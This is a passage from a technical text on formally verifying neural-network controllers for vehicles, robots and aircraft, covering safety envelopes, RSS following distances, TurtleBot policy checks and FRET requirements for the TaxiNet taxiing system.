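This is the threshold that Mitsch and colleagues proved for their ground robot, with the obstacle's speed set to zero. At v = 10 m/s, B = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the vehicle travels 1.01 metres and reaches 10.2 m/s before it can brake, then needs another 10.40 metres to stop. The gap must therefore be more than 11.41 metres. A controller that can only accelerate fully or brake fully must brake when the gap is smaller than this.

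A network can usually choose values in between. For any acceleration a, the same reasoning requires the gap to exceed vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2B. The table shows what this condition allows at 10 metres per second.

| Gap must be more than | Highest safe acceleration |
|---|---|
| 11.41 m | 2 m/s² (full acceleration) |
| 11.20 m | 0.97 m/s² |
| 11.00 m | 0 (constant speed) |
| 10.50 m | −2.47 m/s² (about half braking) |
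| 10.00 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

Below 10 metres, even full braking comes too late, so the controller must never let the vehicle get that close at this speed. In general, the gap must always be greater than v²/2B. This condition is an invariant because if it is true now and the controller picks any command from the envelope, it is still true at the next decision. It is therefore true after every decision, however long the vehicle runs, and the vehicle never reaches the obstacle.

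Researchers write such arguments in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems in which a computer makes decisions and physical quantities change continuously in between. A proof assistant called KeYmaera X checks each step. The main formula has the form

start → [(control; motion)*] gap > 0

The asterisk means that control and motion alternate any number of times, and the square brackets mean that what follows is true after every possible run. "Control" stands for any choice within the envelope, and "motion" for the equations that describe how gap and speed change.

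### From the envelope to a requirement on the network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned an envelope of this kind into a property that a solver can check. For the vehicle above, it says:

For every gap and speed at which the gap is greater than v²/2B, the network shall output an acceleration that the envelope allows.

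They proved that any network with this property inherits the envelope's safety for unlimited time. Like the ten properties for ACAS Xu, this one concerns single outputs, but the proof about motion has already established that these outputs are the right ones to check. That proof also supplies the bounds, so nobody has to decide whether to start checking at 1,800 feet or at 8,600.

Most solvers for neural networks accept only linear conditions, and v² is not linear. Teuber and colleagues therefore enclose the curve between straight lines, use an existing solver to search for counterexamples, and check each candidate against the exact formula. This removes false counterexamples without losing real ones.

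They tried the method on a cruise control that follows a car moving at constant speed, where v is the difference between the two speeds. About 3 percent of inputs to the network, which they had trained by trial and error, produced unsafe accelerations, and some of these led to crashes. They then retrained it, starting about 13 percent of the practice runs in regions where the solver had found counterexamples. After two rounds of retraining, the network was safe except at very small gaps, for which they propose an emergency brake. The final check took 124 seconds. The best closed-loop tool they tried took 711 seconds to show safety for only a tenth of a second of driving, starting from 0.009 percent of the same states.

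The comparison favours the envelope because it leaves out the work of finding and proving one. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) computes an envelope numerically and then verifies it in differential dynamic logic, so engineers don't have to derive every envelope by hand.

The cruise control is also unrealistic. Its braking limit is 100, about ten times the acceleration of gravity if the units are metres and seconds. The car in front never brakes, although a following car most needs a safe distance when the car ahead brakes.

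Another of their experiments shows why engineers should not rely on test flights alone. A network trained to steer a simulated airship around obstacles in gusty wind flew 30,000 time steps without a crash. The solver then found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input range. These commands matter only in rare sequences of gusts, which the simulation's random wind almost never produced.

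### Reversed advisories in aircraft networks

Teuber and colleagues also checked neural networks for a vertical version of ACAS X, which issues advisories telling an aircraft to climb or descend. They used an envelope that earlier researchers had proved for the system, and considered intruders in level flight between 6 and 40 seconds away from a near mid-air collision. The result depended on the previous advisory.

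| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5,259 |
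| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 7,846 |

In one example, the network commands a climb and then a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. The team published one example for each of the six unsafe cases. Five are reversals like this, and in the sixth the network repeats a command to descend. The number of regions does not measure the danger, since a region can be tiny or describe an encounter that hardly ever happens. But the pattern suggests specific fixes, such as retraining the network on encounters in which it reverses direction, or adding a rule that blocks late reversals and proving that the rule is safe.

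"Safe" has a narrow meaning here because the analysis ignores "clear of conflict". It does not cover a network that gives this output when the aircraft needs to climb. Teuber and colleagues found collisions even after "do not climb" and "do not descend" when the intruder was itself climbing or descending.

### Assuming what other drivers will do

The envelope for a stationary obstacle is too cautious for traffic. A car that kept enough distance to stop if the car ahead stopped instantly would leave gaps that other drivers would fill. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a rule that accounts for the distance the car ahead travels while braking. They call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

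*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) traces the idea to the duty of care in tort law. The following car must keep a distance that depends on both speeds, its own response time and maximum acceleration, the weakest braking it promises to apply, and the strongest braking it expects from the car ahead. In the worst case, the follower accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes at the promised minimum, while the leader brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can. The required gap is

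v²/2B + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT) − u²/2C

where u is the leader's speed and C its strongest assumed braking. If the result is negative, no gap is necessary. The first two terms are the envelope for a stationary obstacle, and the last is the leader's braking distance. When the gap becomes too short, the follower has to brake at B or harder. RSS defines a similar distance to the side.

If both cars travel at 10 metres per second and C is 8 m/s², the leader needs 6.25 metres to stop, so the required gap falls from 11.41 metres to 5.16. Running part of the driving software on a remote computer lengthens the response time. If the connection adds 0.2 seconds, the required gap rises to 8.08 metres.

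*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in KeYmaera X and proves that cars following it do not collide with the car ahead, but the proof depends on everyone cooperating. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as a set of rules that would lead to zero accidents if all cars followed them. A car that obeys the rules can still be in a crash that another driver causes. RSS is therefore useful for assigning blame, but passengers usually expect a car to do more than avoid being at fault.

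The rule can also be stricter than necessary. *ScenePilot* (2026) notes that a car that can no longer brake in time may still be able to steer around the obstacle. An engineer who counts RSS distance violations in test drives will therefore include many situations where a collision was still avoidable.

### When the assumptions are wrong

The table shows what happens to each kind of proof when one assumption in its model is false. The impact speeds are for a vehicle that starts to accelerate just as the gap reaches the minimum its rule allows, and then brakes as hard as it can.

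| False assumption | ACAS Xu reachability | Envelope for a stationary obstacle | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the vehicle responds | The drone turns late or weakly and leaves the calculated boxes | Braking is 4 m/s² instead of 5: impact at 4.6 m/s | The same impact, if the leader still brakes at 8 m/s² |
| What the sensors report | The true position lies outside the starting box | The reported gap is 0.5 m too long: impact at 2.2 m/s | The same impact; a leader's speed read 1 m/s too high also shortens the gap by 1.3 m |
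| What others do | The intruder turns | The obstacle approaches at 1.5 m/s: the vehicle is still moving at 4.4 m/s on impact | The leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8: impact at 3.5 m/s |

Braking is the easiest of these to handle, because engineers can measure it. Mitsch and colleagues point out that B can be the minimum the brakes are specified to deliver, which is safer, or what they can achieve on the current surface, which allows more speed. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) describes how a vehicle could move from the first value toward the second. The vehicle repeatedly has to stop within a fixed distance, and its braking strength is unknown at the start. It begins with the most pessimistic value, drives only as fast as that value allows, brakes fully and measures the result. As measurements accumulate, it raises its estimate but keeps it below the true value with high probability.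 In the simulated example, the true braking strength is twice the pessimistic value, so the vehicle can eventually drive about 40 percent faster than at the start.

This works because every safe stop also provides information about the brakes. But the model assumes that the brakes' true strength never changes. If a vehicle has learned its limit on dry asphalt and then reaches a wet stretch, its estimate will be too high, and it will detect the error only by stopping too late. It would need to return to the pessimistic value whenever the surface might have changed.

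Engineers can account for sensing errors by lengthening the required gap, as they did for the delivery robot, or by enlarging the boxes in a reachability analysis. Larger boxes make false alarms more likely and so reduce the share of states that the analysis can prove safe. Neither remedy helps when the sensors miss the obstacle, because then the controller has no gap to compare with the threshold. A monitor that checks the network's commands against the envelope has the same weakness if it uses the same sensors.

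Assumptions about other people's behaviour are the hardest to get right, because measurement alone cannot settle them. Assuming that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² shortens the gap, but leaves the follower at risk if that car has better brakes, or if it hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once. Covering the second case requires returning to 11.41 metres. Choosing between the two distances means deciding how much risk passengers should bear to keep traffic flowing, so engineers should not make that choice alone. Regulators and the public must be able to see which value of C a manufacturer has chosen, and why.

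## An indoor robot checked for collisions and endless loops

Teuber and colleagues derived a requirement for their cruise control from equations for how the gap to the car ahead changes. Nobody can write such equations for a robot that enters a room without a map, because its next sensor readings depend on furniture it hasn't detected yet. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) checked such a robot in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*. They say their work is the first to show that verification can filter out flawed learned policies for real robots. This early study used a very small network, with 483 parameters compared with about 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network.

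### Seven distances and three moves

The robot is a TurtleBot 3, a research platform about 14 by 18 centimetres across, with a laser scanner at its centre that measures distances. The team used seven beams, spaced 30 degrees apart to cover the half-circle in front of the robot, and limited their range to one metre. The network takes these seven distances, plus the distance and direction of the target, and computes a score for each of three actions: move forward 5 centimetres, turn left 30 degrees on the spot, or turn right 30 degrees. The robot carries out the action with the highest score, then measures again and keeps no memory of earlier readings.

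The team trained the network by trial and error in a simulator. The robot received a reward for getting closer to the target, a bonus for reaching it and a penalty for hitting something. The team used three training algorithms: DDQN, which learns the long-term value of each action; Reinforce, which adjusts the probability of each action directly; and PPO, which Senczyszyn and colleagues also used for the delivery drone. They ran each algorithm with 52 random seeds and kept five policies per seed, with different amounts of training. All 780 policies had a success rate of at least 96 percent during training.

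### From two expectations to six properties

The first expectation is that the robot does not hit walls. Turning on the spot doesn't change its position, so only a forward step can cause a collision. Because the scanner sits in the middle of the robot, the team took 13.5 centimetres as the shortest distance it can report. Adding one step of 5 centimetres gives 18.5. The property for an obstacle straight ahead is:

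If the middle beam reads 13.5 to 18.5 cm, every other beam reads at least 20 cm, and the target is at least 20 cm away, then "forward" does not have the highest score.

Two more properties cover obstacles 30 degrees to the left and right. The 20-centimetre condition ensures that the robot has another way to go, so a forward step is clearly a mistake.

However, this condition excludes most encounters with a flat wall. If a wall is 14 centimetres straight ahead, the two neighbouring beams hit it at about 16 centimetres, which is below 20, so the property does not apply. It covers a wall straight ahead only between 17.3 and 18.5 centimetres away. The robot's last decision before contact can come between 13.5 and 18.5 centimetres, so the property does not cover about three in four head-on approaches. Applying the condition only to the four outer beams, which read at least 27 centimetres in such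 an approach, would have covered these approaches too.

The second expectation, that the robot reaches its destination, is harder to formalise because nobody can state what counts as progress around an obstacle without a map. Amir and colleagues therefore checked a weaker property, that the robot never turns on the spot forever, by looking for two patterns. In an alternating loop, the robot turns right and then left. In a full cycle, it makes twelve turns in the same direction. Both patterns return the robot to its starting position with the same readings. Since the network has no memory, the same readings always produce the same action, so the robot repeats the pattern endlessly.

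These are the only ways such a robot can turn forever among stationary obstacles. It either reverses its turn at some point, and so alternates between two headings, or keeps turning the same way until it completes a circle. But a policy that passes these checks can still keep driving around a table without reaching the target.

### Chaining copies of the network

The solver needs one copy of the network for each decision it checks. To check two decisions in a row, engineers give it two copies and add equations that link their inputs. The team kept these equations simple by setting the angle between beams equal to the angle of a turn, so a turn shifts the readings by one beam. Suppose the beams read, from left to right, 90, 80, 30, 25, 60, 100 and 100 centimetres. After a right turn they read 80, 30, 25, 60, 100, 100 and one new distance. The distance to the target stays the same, and its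 direction shifts by 30 degrees. The solver then searches for readings at which the first copy outputs "right" and the second outputs "left".

Checking a full cycle takes twelve copies of the network. The robot faces only twelve directions in a full turn, so twelve distances and the target's position describe all the steps. But each copy has 32 neurons that may be on or off, which gives about 4 billion combinations for one copy and about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ for twelve. The solver, Marabou, can skip most of them, but the running time still rises steeply with the number of steps. One-step checks usually took seconds, two-step checks minutes and twelve-step checks a few hours. Marabou returned no result for 451 of the 1,560 twelve-step checks within the twelve-hour limit for each.

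To reduce computation, the team also cut each layer of the network from the 64 neurons of an earlier design to 16, and accuracy stayed similar. The linking equations work only for turns, because after a forward step every beam may hit a different point. The study therefore did not check sequences of several steps that include forward movement. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that multi-step verification still has no standard benchmarks, and attributes this to the difficulty of modelling surroundings and uncertainty.

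### How 778 of 780 policies failed

The table shows how many of the 260 policies from each algorithm broke each property.

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| No collision front left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| No collision front right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| No alternating loop | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| No full cycle to the left | 56 (127 undecided) | 5 (70 undecided) | 26 (36 undecided) |
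| No full cycle to the right | 56 (143 undecided) | 120 (43 undecided) | 30 (32 undecided) |

In all, 752 policies violated at least one collision property. Of the remaining 28 policies, 26 violated a loop property. Only two policies, both trained with PPO, had no known violations. The team reproduced some of the collisions and loops on the physical robot.

Verification revealed large differences that the success rates had not shown. Twenty-four PPO policies passed all three collision checks, compared with four from Reinforce and none from DDQN. The Reinforce policies were much more likely to circle to the right than to the left, although the task is symmetrical. More training did not always help. In 21 cases, a DDQN policy had no full cycle in a given direction, but a policy from the same seed with more training had one. This happened ten times with Reinforce and once with PPO. A proof therefore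 applies to only one set of weights, and engineers have to repeat the verification after any further training.

The team also tried a method that needs less computation, which starts from one set of readings and changes them step by step towards a violation. It found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that Marabou found, so engineers who relied on it would have approved some unsafe policies.

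Calling the two surviving policies "verified" overstates their guarantees. Amir and colleagues counted a collision only if the score for "forward" beat the other scores by a set margin. They chose the margin so that the top score led by less than that in about three quarters of a policy's ordinary decisions. This made the comparison between algorithms fairer, because their scores are on different scales. But the robot moves forward whenever "forward" has the highest score, even if the lead is smaller than the margin, so a surviving policy could still drive it into an obstacle. Repeating the one-step checks on these two policies without a margin would take seconds, and engineers should do it before relying on the result.

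### Choosing between the last two

To choose between the two remaining policies, the team checked how close an obstacle straight ahead could be before each policy would never move forward, even with free space around the robot. They searched by repeatedly halving the range between 18 centimetres and one metre. One policy could still move forward with an obstacle slightly more than 42 centimetres away, while the other needed 88 centimetres. The team preferred the first because it takes shorter paths and can reach targets near obstacles. The second might never reach a charging dock half a metre from a wall.

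A programmer could prevent every collision in the table without verifying the network, by adding a rule that blocks "forward" whenever one of the three front beams reads less than 18.5 centimetres. But if the rule only blocks the step, the robot stays where it is, its readings don't change and the network outputs "forward" again, so the robot never arrives. To avoid this, the rule also has to select another action, such as the turn with the higher score, and the engineers then have to check the network and the rule together for loops. Amir and colleagues make the related point that such rules prevent bad actions but are less suited to specifying good ones.

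### What a hazard analysis would have added

The study began with properties that were natural to write for this network. An analyst using STPA would have asked in which situations "forward" is an unsafe control action, and the six properties leave out several of those situations. The requirements in the table are only suggestions.

| Situation | Why the properties miss it | Possible requirement |
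|---|---|---|
| A person walks towards the robot | The 18.5 cm allow only for the robot's own step | Detect people farther away and stop earlier |
| A person steps out of a doorway at the side | At 1.5 m/s, the person covers 30 cm in 0.2 seconds | Slow down beside doorways |
| A glass door | The laser can pass through and measure the wall behind | Add a sensor that detects glass, such as ultrasound |
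| A chair leg between two beams | At 18.5 cm, neighbouring beams are almost 10 cm apart | Use more of the scanner's beams |
| A faulty beam that always reads one metre | The network receives a clear path | Check each beam against a known distance at the charging dock |

The requirement in the first row would have changed the design. The passive-safety formula that Mitsch and colleagues proved gives a threshold of 1.04 metres for a robot moving at 0.2 metres per second, if its braking, acceleration and reaction time match those of the delivery robot and people walk at 1.5 metres per second. The scanner can measure up to 3.5 metres, but the team limited the beams to one metre, just short of the threshold, so no network could meet the requirement with the readings it received. The policy that keeps 88 centimetres away may also be the better choice around people, despite its longer paths. Amir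 and colleagues leave moving objects to future work.

A hazard analysis would also help engineers decide how strictly to treat the loops. A robot that turns forever in an empty room wastes time, but in a doorway during a fire it can block people's escape. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, 2023), a thesis by one of the study's two lead authors, distinguishes soft requirements, which a policy may occasionally break, from hard ones, which engineers should verify before deployment. Whether a requirement is soft or hard depends on where the robot will work and who else is there, so it cannot be determined by the algorithm.

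### Estimating how often a policy fails

A counterexample shows that dangerous readings exist, but not how often the robot will encounter them. Researchers at the University of Liverpool have tried to estimate this. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, divide the possible starting states into groups and calculate

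probability of failure = sum over all groups of (share of missions that start there × probability of failure from there)

Suppose an office robot starts 90 percent of its trips on open floor, 9 percent among furniture and 1 percent in a doorway. It fails on 0.01 percent of the trips that start on open floor, 1 percent of those that start among furniture and 20 percent of those that start in a doorway, so its overall failure rate is about 0.3 percent. In a building where 81 percent of trips start on open floor, 9 percent among furniture and 10 percent in a doorway, the same policy fails on about 2.1 percent of trips. The accuracy of such an estimate therefore depends on the data on how people will use the robot.

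The team tried the method on an underwater robot that docks in a cage. For each of 500 starting states, they used reachability analysis to calculate where the robot could go, and counted the state as unsafe if any calculated position touched the cage. Because reachability analysis produces false alarms, this counted more states as unsafe than ordinary simulation did. With the original version of their tool, the calculated regions grew so fast that almost every starting state appeared unsafe. The method also needs a complete model of the robot's surroundings, which a robot without a map does not have.

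*Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, by Dong, Zhao and Huang, avoids the need for such a model. They sort the robot's states into risk levels by distance to the nearest obstacle, such as more than three metres, two to three, and one to two. They count how often the robot moves from one level to another in recorded runs, and a model checker uses these frequencies to calculate the probability of a crash and how quickly the robot recovers from a risky position. They call a policy that drives in circles "safe but unacceptable". The method can include moving obstacles, but it treats a robot backing away from a wall the same as one driving towards it at the same distance. It also assigns zero probability to a crash that never occurred in the recorded runs, unless engineers add other evidence.

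A more recent Liverpool study shows that a safety score can be misleading. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained policies to avoid both the worst outcomes and poor average ones. For each state along a run, they calculated every action the network could output if its inputs were slightly wrong, then simulated nine of these actions for one time step. Their safety rate is the share of states in which none of the nine led to a collision. When they moved the policy from simulation to a real robot, collisions rose from 1.7 to 8.0 percent of runs, but the safety rate barely changed, from 99.1 to 99.2 percent.

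The team takes the steady rate as a sign that the policy keeps its safety margins in the real world, but it is better evidence that the rate measures the wrong thing. A run contains roughly 90 states, so a robot that is safe in all but the last one scores almost 99 percent and still crashes. In simulation, a policy trained without any safety constraint crashed in 15 percent of runs and scored 98.4 percent, while another crashed in only 4 percent but scored lower, at 97.4 percent. An operator should look at collisions per trip first. The team acknowledges that its check is not a formal proof of closed-loop safety.

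### Larger policies

Researchers can now better identify where a policy fails. Some tools map the whole region of inputs that lead to a bad action, so engineers know where to retrain. Marzari and colleagues report a comparison on a network that avoids other aircraft by climbing or descending. An exact method took 6,352 seconds to map this region, while a sampling method covered about 90 percent of it in 0.3 seconds, with a small error. The sampling method is useful for debugging, but not for a proof, which must cover the whole region.

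Robots that remember earlier readings are harder to check. A network with memory can respond differently to the same readings, so returning to the same position no longer proves that the robot is in a loop. The solver has to consider every memory state that a real history of readings could produce. Existing methods also include states that no history could produce, which causes false alarms. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a probabilistic method for networks with memory on simulated navigation tasks of increasing size. The tool used by He and colleagues requires compact networks, so even the network they checked, which had no memory, had only 26 neurons per layer.

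Policies built on vision and language models are far beyond what this kind of verification can handle. Such a policy takes camera images and an instruction, such as to put a can in a bowl, and outputs the robot's movements. It typically has billions of parameters. Marzari and colleagues list transformers, the type of network behind these models, as an open problem. Most solvers rely on neurons whose output is piecewise linear, but transformers also use operations that aren't, and they process histories of varying length. Even if solvers could handle transformers, engineers would still lack a precise property to prove about the camera images.

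In this field, "verification" often means evaluation by a learned model rather than formal proof. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a robot policy that generates ten candidate sequences of actions and runs each in its own simulation. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, then judges from images whether the robot achieved its subtask. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, cites work on learned reward models and learned simulators. Such models can make a robot more reliable, but they can be wrong, so they provide only test evidence.

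Engineers can still prove that individual commands stay within limits. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses such limits because it cannot guarantee absolute safety for a robot without a map. One limit requires the distance ahead, minus 0.17, to be at least 0.015 times the forward command. A few lines of conventional code could enforce it on any policy, including one with billions of parameters, provided the scanner detects the obstacle. Such a limit is harder to find for a robot arm in a kitchen, because the arm has to touch things.

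## An aircraft that taxis by camera

Engineers can state what an aircraft must do and work out which of a network's errors would stop it from doing so, even though they cannot prove that the network reads camera images correctly. Researchers from NASA, Boeing and several universities have tried this with TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that guides aircraft along taxiways.

TaxiNet receives colour photographs of 360 by 200 pixels from a camera on the aircraft. It estimates the same two quantities from each photograph as the runway aid that Paul and colleagues assessed: the cross-track error, which is the distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle to that line in degrees. A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft back towards the line, and the cycle repeats with the next photograph.

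Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, tested the network on 11,108 images. Its estimates were off by an average of 1.2 metres for position and 7.9 degrees for heading. Their industrial partner required the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centre line, because any further would put it off the taxiway, and to keep its heading within 35 degrees of the line, because it would be difficult to manoeuvre at a larger angle.

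### Requirements for the aircraft, the component and the model

In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) advise the FAA and the industry's standards committees on what evidence developers of an airborne network should have to provide. The evidence covers the requirements, the data, the network's performance both during development and on the aircraft's computer, its integration into the wider system, and the checks on each of these. They do not specify how much evidence is enough for a given severity of failure, which is the first thing the developer of a level A system would need to know.

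The NASA team writes requirements at three levels, from the aircraft down to the learned component and then the model. The learned component is the network plus the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The model is the trained network alone. Each requirement appears in plain English and in FRETISH, the restricted English of NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET).

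| Level | Plain English | FRETISH |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | It is extremely unlikely to leave the taxiway | The aircraft shall with probability <= 0.001 eventually satisfy absReal(cte) > 8 |
| Component | It very probably reports the cross-track error within T seconds of receiving an image | Upon imageReceived the component shall with a probability ≥ 0.98 within T seconds outputCTE |
| Model | Its output does not fluctuate | The DNN shall always satisfy absReal(output − preReal(output)) <= theta |

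In these lines, cte is the cross-track error, absReal takes the absolute value so that errors to the left and right are treated the same, and preReal gives the previous value. Engineers still have to choose T and theta.

Nothing connects the numbers at the three levels. A network that always reported "0 metres, 0 degrees" would answer in time and never fluctuate, so it would meet both of the lower requirements in the table even if the aircraft left the taxiway. The limit of 0.001 also looks like a placeholder. An airline with 500 flights a day taxis about a thousand times, so at this rate one of its aircraft would leave the taxiway about once a day. *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) lists a similar requirement for TaxiNet that must hold 100 percent of the time.

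### From a sentence to a formula

A FRETISH requirement has up to seven fields. Engineers must name a component, write "shall" and state a response, which is the property the component has to satisfy. They may add a scope (a mode such as automatic take-off), a condition, a probability and a timing. FRET picks a formula for that combination of fields and inserts the engineers' variables.

The probability field is new. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, presented it in December 2025. One of their examples comes from the aerospace company RTX and concerns a detector that must notice when something enters the runway, which pilots call an incursion:

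whenever q_k RunwayIntrusionDetector shall with probability > 0.9999 within 10 ticks satisfy incursionDetected

The variable q_k stands for an incursion, and a tick is one step of the system's clock. FRET translates the sentence into probabilistic temporal logic, a notation for when events happen and how likely they are:

P≥1[ G( q_k ⇒ P>0.9999[ F≤10 incursionDetected ] ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
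| P≥1[ … ] | With probability 1, the following is true of a run of the system |
| G | At every point in time |
| q_k ⇒ | If there is an incursion, then |
| P>0.9999[ … ] | With a probability above 99.99 percent, counted from that point |
| F≤10 | Now or within the next ten ticks |
| incursionDetected | The detector reports the incursion |

Small differences in wording change the formula. "Whenever" applies at every tick of an incursion, while "upon" applies only when the incursion begins. An alarm that sounds once and stops would satisfy the "upon" version but would violate the "whenever" version if the incursion lasted long enough.

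Once the requirements are formulas, FRET can check whether they are realisable, meaning that some component could satisfy all of them whatever inputs it receives. Suppose one requirement limits the reported heading error to between −90 and 90 degrees, and another requires the value 999 when the image is blank. Each is reasonable alone, but no component can meet both when the image is blank. FRET finds the smallest sets of conflicting requirements and displays an example of the conflict. For now, the check works only for requirements without probabilities, which excludes the most important requirement in the table above.

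FRET also generates test cases. For example, a requirement might be that whenever the image is clear, the estimate shall immediately be within a metre of the true distance. A useful test combines a blurred image with an estimate that is more than a metre off, so that the requirement holds only because of its condition. A blurred image with an accurate estimate is less useful, because the requirement would hold even without the condition. This approach measures how thoroughly the tests cover the requirements, which is meaningful for a neural network even though code coverage is not. The engineers must still find a blurred image that produces such an error.

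Finally, FRET exports its formulas to other tools. Model checkers such as NuSMV and Kind 2 search a model of the system for violations, PRISM calculates probabilities, and Copilot and R2U2 produce monitors that check the requirements during operation.

### Correct grammar, wrong requirement

A precise requirement can still be the wrong one, as in several examples that Agogino and colleagues printed, which do not match the English text beside them.

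| Intended requirement | FRETISH as printed | What the FRETISH version means |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is extremely unlikely to turn more than 35 degrees | with probability ≤ 0.002 eventually satisfy absReal(he) ≤ 35 | The aircraft is extremely unlikely ever to be within 35 degrees |
| Over one second, the component classifies at least half the images correctly | every 5 ticks satisfy correctlyClassifiedImages > 2 | With ticks of 0.1 seconds, it must do so in half a second |
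| Near the right border, the aircraft does not keep moving right | Whenever he > limit the aircraft shall for T seconds satisfy dhe_dt <= 0 | Once it points far enough to the right, it does not turn farther right |
| With correct inputs, the output error never exceeds 0.01 | within 1 seconds satisfy absReal(zt − z) <= 0.01 | The error may exceed 0.01 for up to a second |

The heading requirement is the reverse of what was intended. An aircraft that sets off along the centre line immediately has a heading error within 35 degrees, so every aircraft that works properly violates the requirement. The mistake seems to have begun in the English wording. Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote that the aircraft shall never turn more than a prescribed amount, and gave the safe range, |he| ≤ 35, in brackets. The NASA team rephrased both of their limits as probabilities of an unsafe event. It changed the bracketed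 range for distance to the unsafe one, |cte| > 8, but kept the safe range for heading, and the FRETISH version repeats the error. Mavridou and colleagues gave the inequality the right way round in their talk the same year.

In the requirement on images, one image arrives every 0.2 seconds. A full second contains five images, so classifying "more than 2" correctly means classifying at least half correctly. Half a second contains only two or three images, and when it contains two, no network can classify more than two correctly. The requirement should refer to ten ticks, and the writer may have counted images instead.

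The border requirement is the most dangerous of the four because it looks reasonable. An aircraft two metres from the edge, rolling at 5 metres per second with its heading a constant ten degrees to the right, leaves the taxiway in 2.3 seconds without violating the requirement, because its heading never increases.

FRET would probably have rejected the line about images, because the grammar published in 2025 has no "every" timing option. The other three lines contain no such obvious error. The realisability check would not have helped with the heading requirement either, since it does not handle probabilities. But anyone who tried the formula on one example, such as an aircraft rolling straight down the centre line, would have noticed the problem.

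### Validating the translation

FRET's developers also had to make sure that the tool translates each sentence correctly, which included deciding where to put the probability. If it came first, it would apply to the whole requirement, including the condition. Suppose something enters the runway during one take-off in 10,000, and the detector never works. "If there is an incursion, the detector reports it" would still be true of 99.99 percent of take-offs, so the detector would pass a requirement of 99.9 percent. Mavridou and colleagues therefore placed the probability after the condition, so that it applies only once an incursion has occurred.

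The extended language has 560 combinations of scope, condition, probability and timing. To validate the formulas, the team generated small random models in which each move from one state to another has a given probability. A separate program listed every path through a model and used the meaning of the fields to determine whether the requirement held. PRISM then evaluated FRET's formula on the same model, and any disagreement between the two results pointed to a fault.

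This exposed an error in requirements that apply only in a certain mode. If the aircraft entered automatic take-off and never left it, the original formula imposed no constraint. The wrong and right versions differed by one keyword, and the team, which has long experience with formal logic, considers the error easy to miss by eye. The validation is not exhaustive, and the separate program reuses code from the original FRET, so a misunderstanding common to both could go undetected. The team's mathematical proof covers only the grammar of the formulas.

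The extended language could express 313 of 370 probabilistic requirements from the research literature and public collections, and all 21 that RTX supplied. Most of the failures involved time limits that FRET cannot yet express, such as "between 0.5 and 2 time units". Confirming that the 21 RTX formulas matched their intended meaning took about 30 hours of discussion. Even so, the published English version of one RTX requirement specifies a probability above "0.99%", while its FRETISH version has 0.9999, which is almost certainly correct.

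### FRET in four projects

Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, describe how they used the original tool, without probabilities, in four projects.

| System | Source of the requirements | Number in FRETISH | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engine controller | 14 requirements and 20 test cases from Collins Aerospace | 42 | Attempted checks of a Simulink model |
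| Lung ventilator | Documentation of a published case study | 121 of 142 | An Event-B model |
| Inspection rover | A hazard analysis | 28 | Model checking and Event-B proofs |
| Robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages | A model of the almost finished system | 20 | Program proofs and runtime monitors |

FRET's diagrams and explanations helped the engineers in the aircraft and space projects see their systems differently. In the space project, monitors built from the requirements also revealed mistakes in the requirements, which the team corrected.

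The team also found that FRETISH has no way to write "for every sensor", so they had to use naming conventions or add this by hand later. Changes between modes are awkward to express. Engineers can mark one requirement as the child of another, but FRET does not check that meeting the children ensures the parent. The same gap exists between the three levels of TaxiNet requirements. The team also struggled to attach requirements to the engine controller's Simulink model because the model was so large.

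Farrell and colleagues are not entirely independent judges, since Farrell also worked on the probabilistic extension and FRET developers took part in some of the projects. Their examples also show that a formal requirement can be too weak. One requires that the spacecraft's position never equal its target's. But two objects that are each two metres wide collide when their centres are two metres apart, before their positions are equal. The FRETISH sentence is a faithful translation of the English, so checking the translation would not reveal the problem.

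### Replacing the network with its error rates

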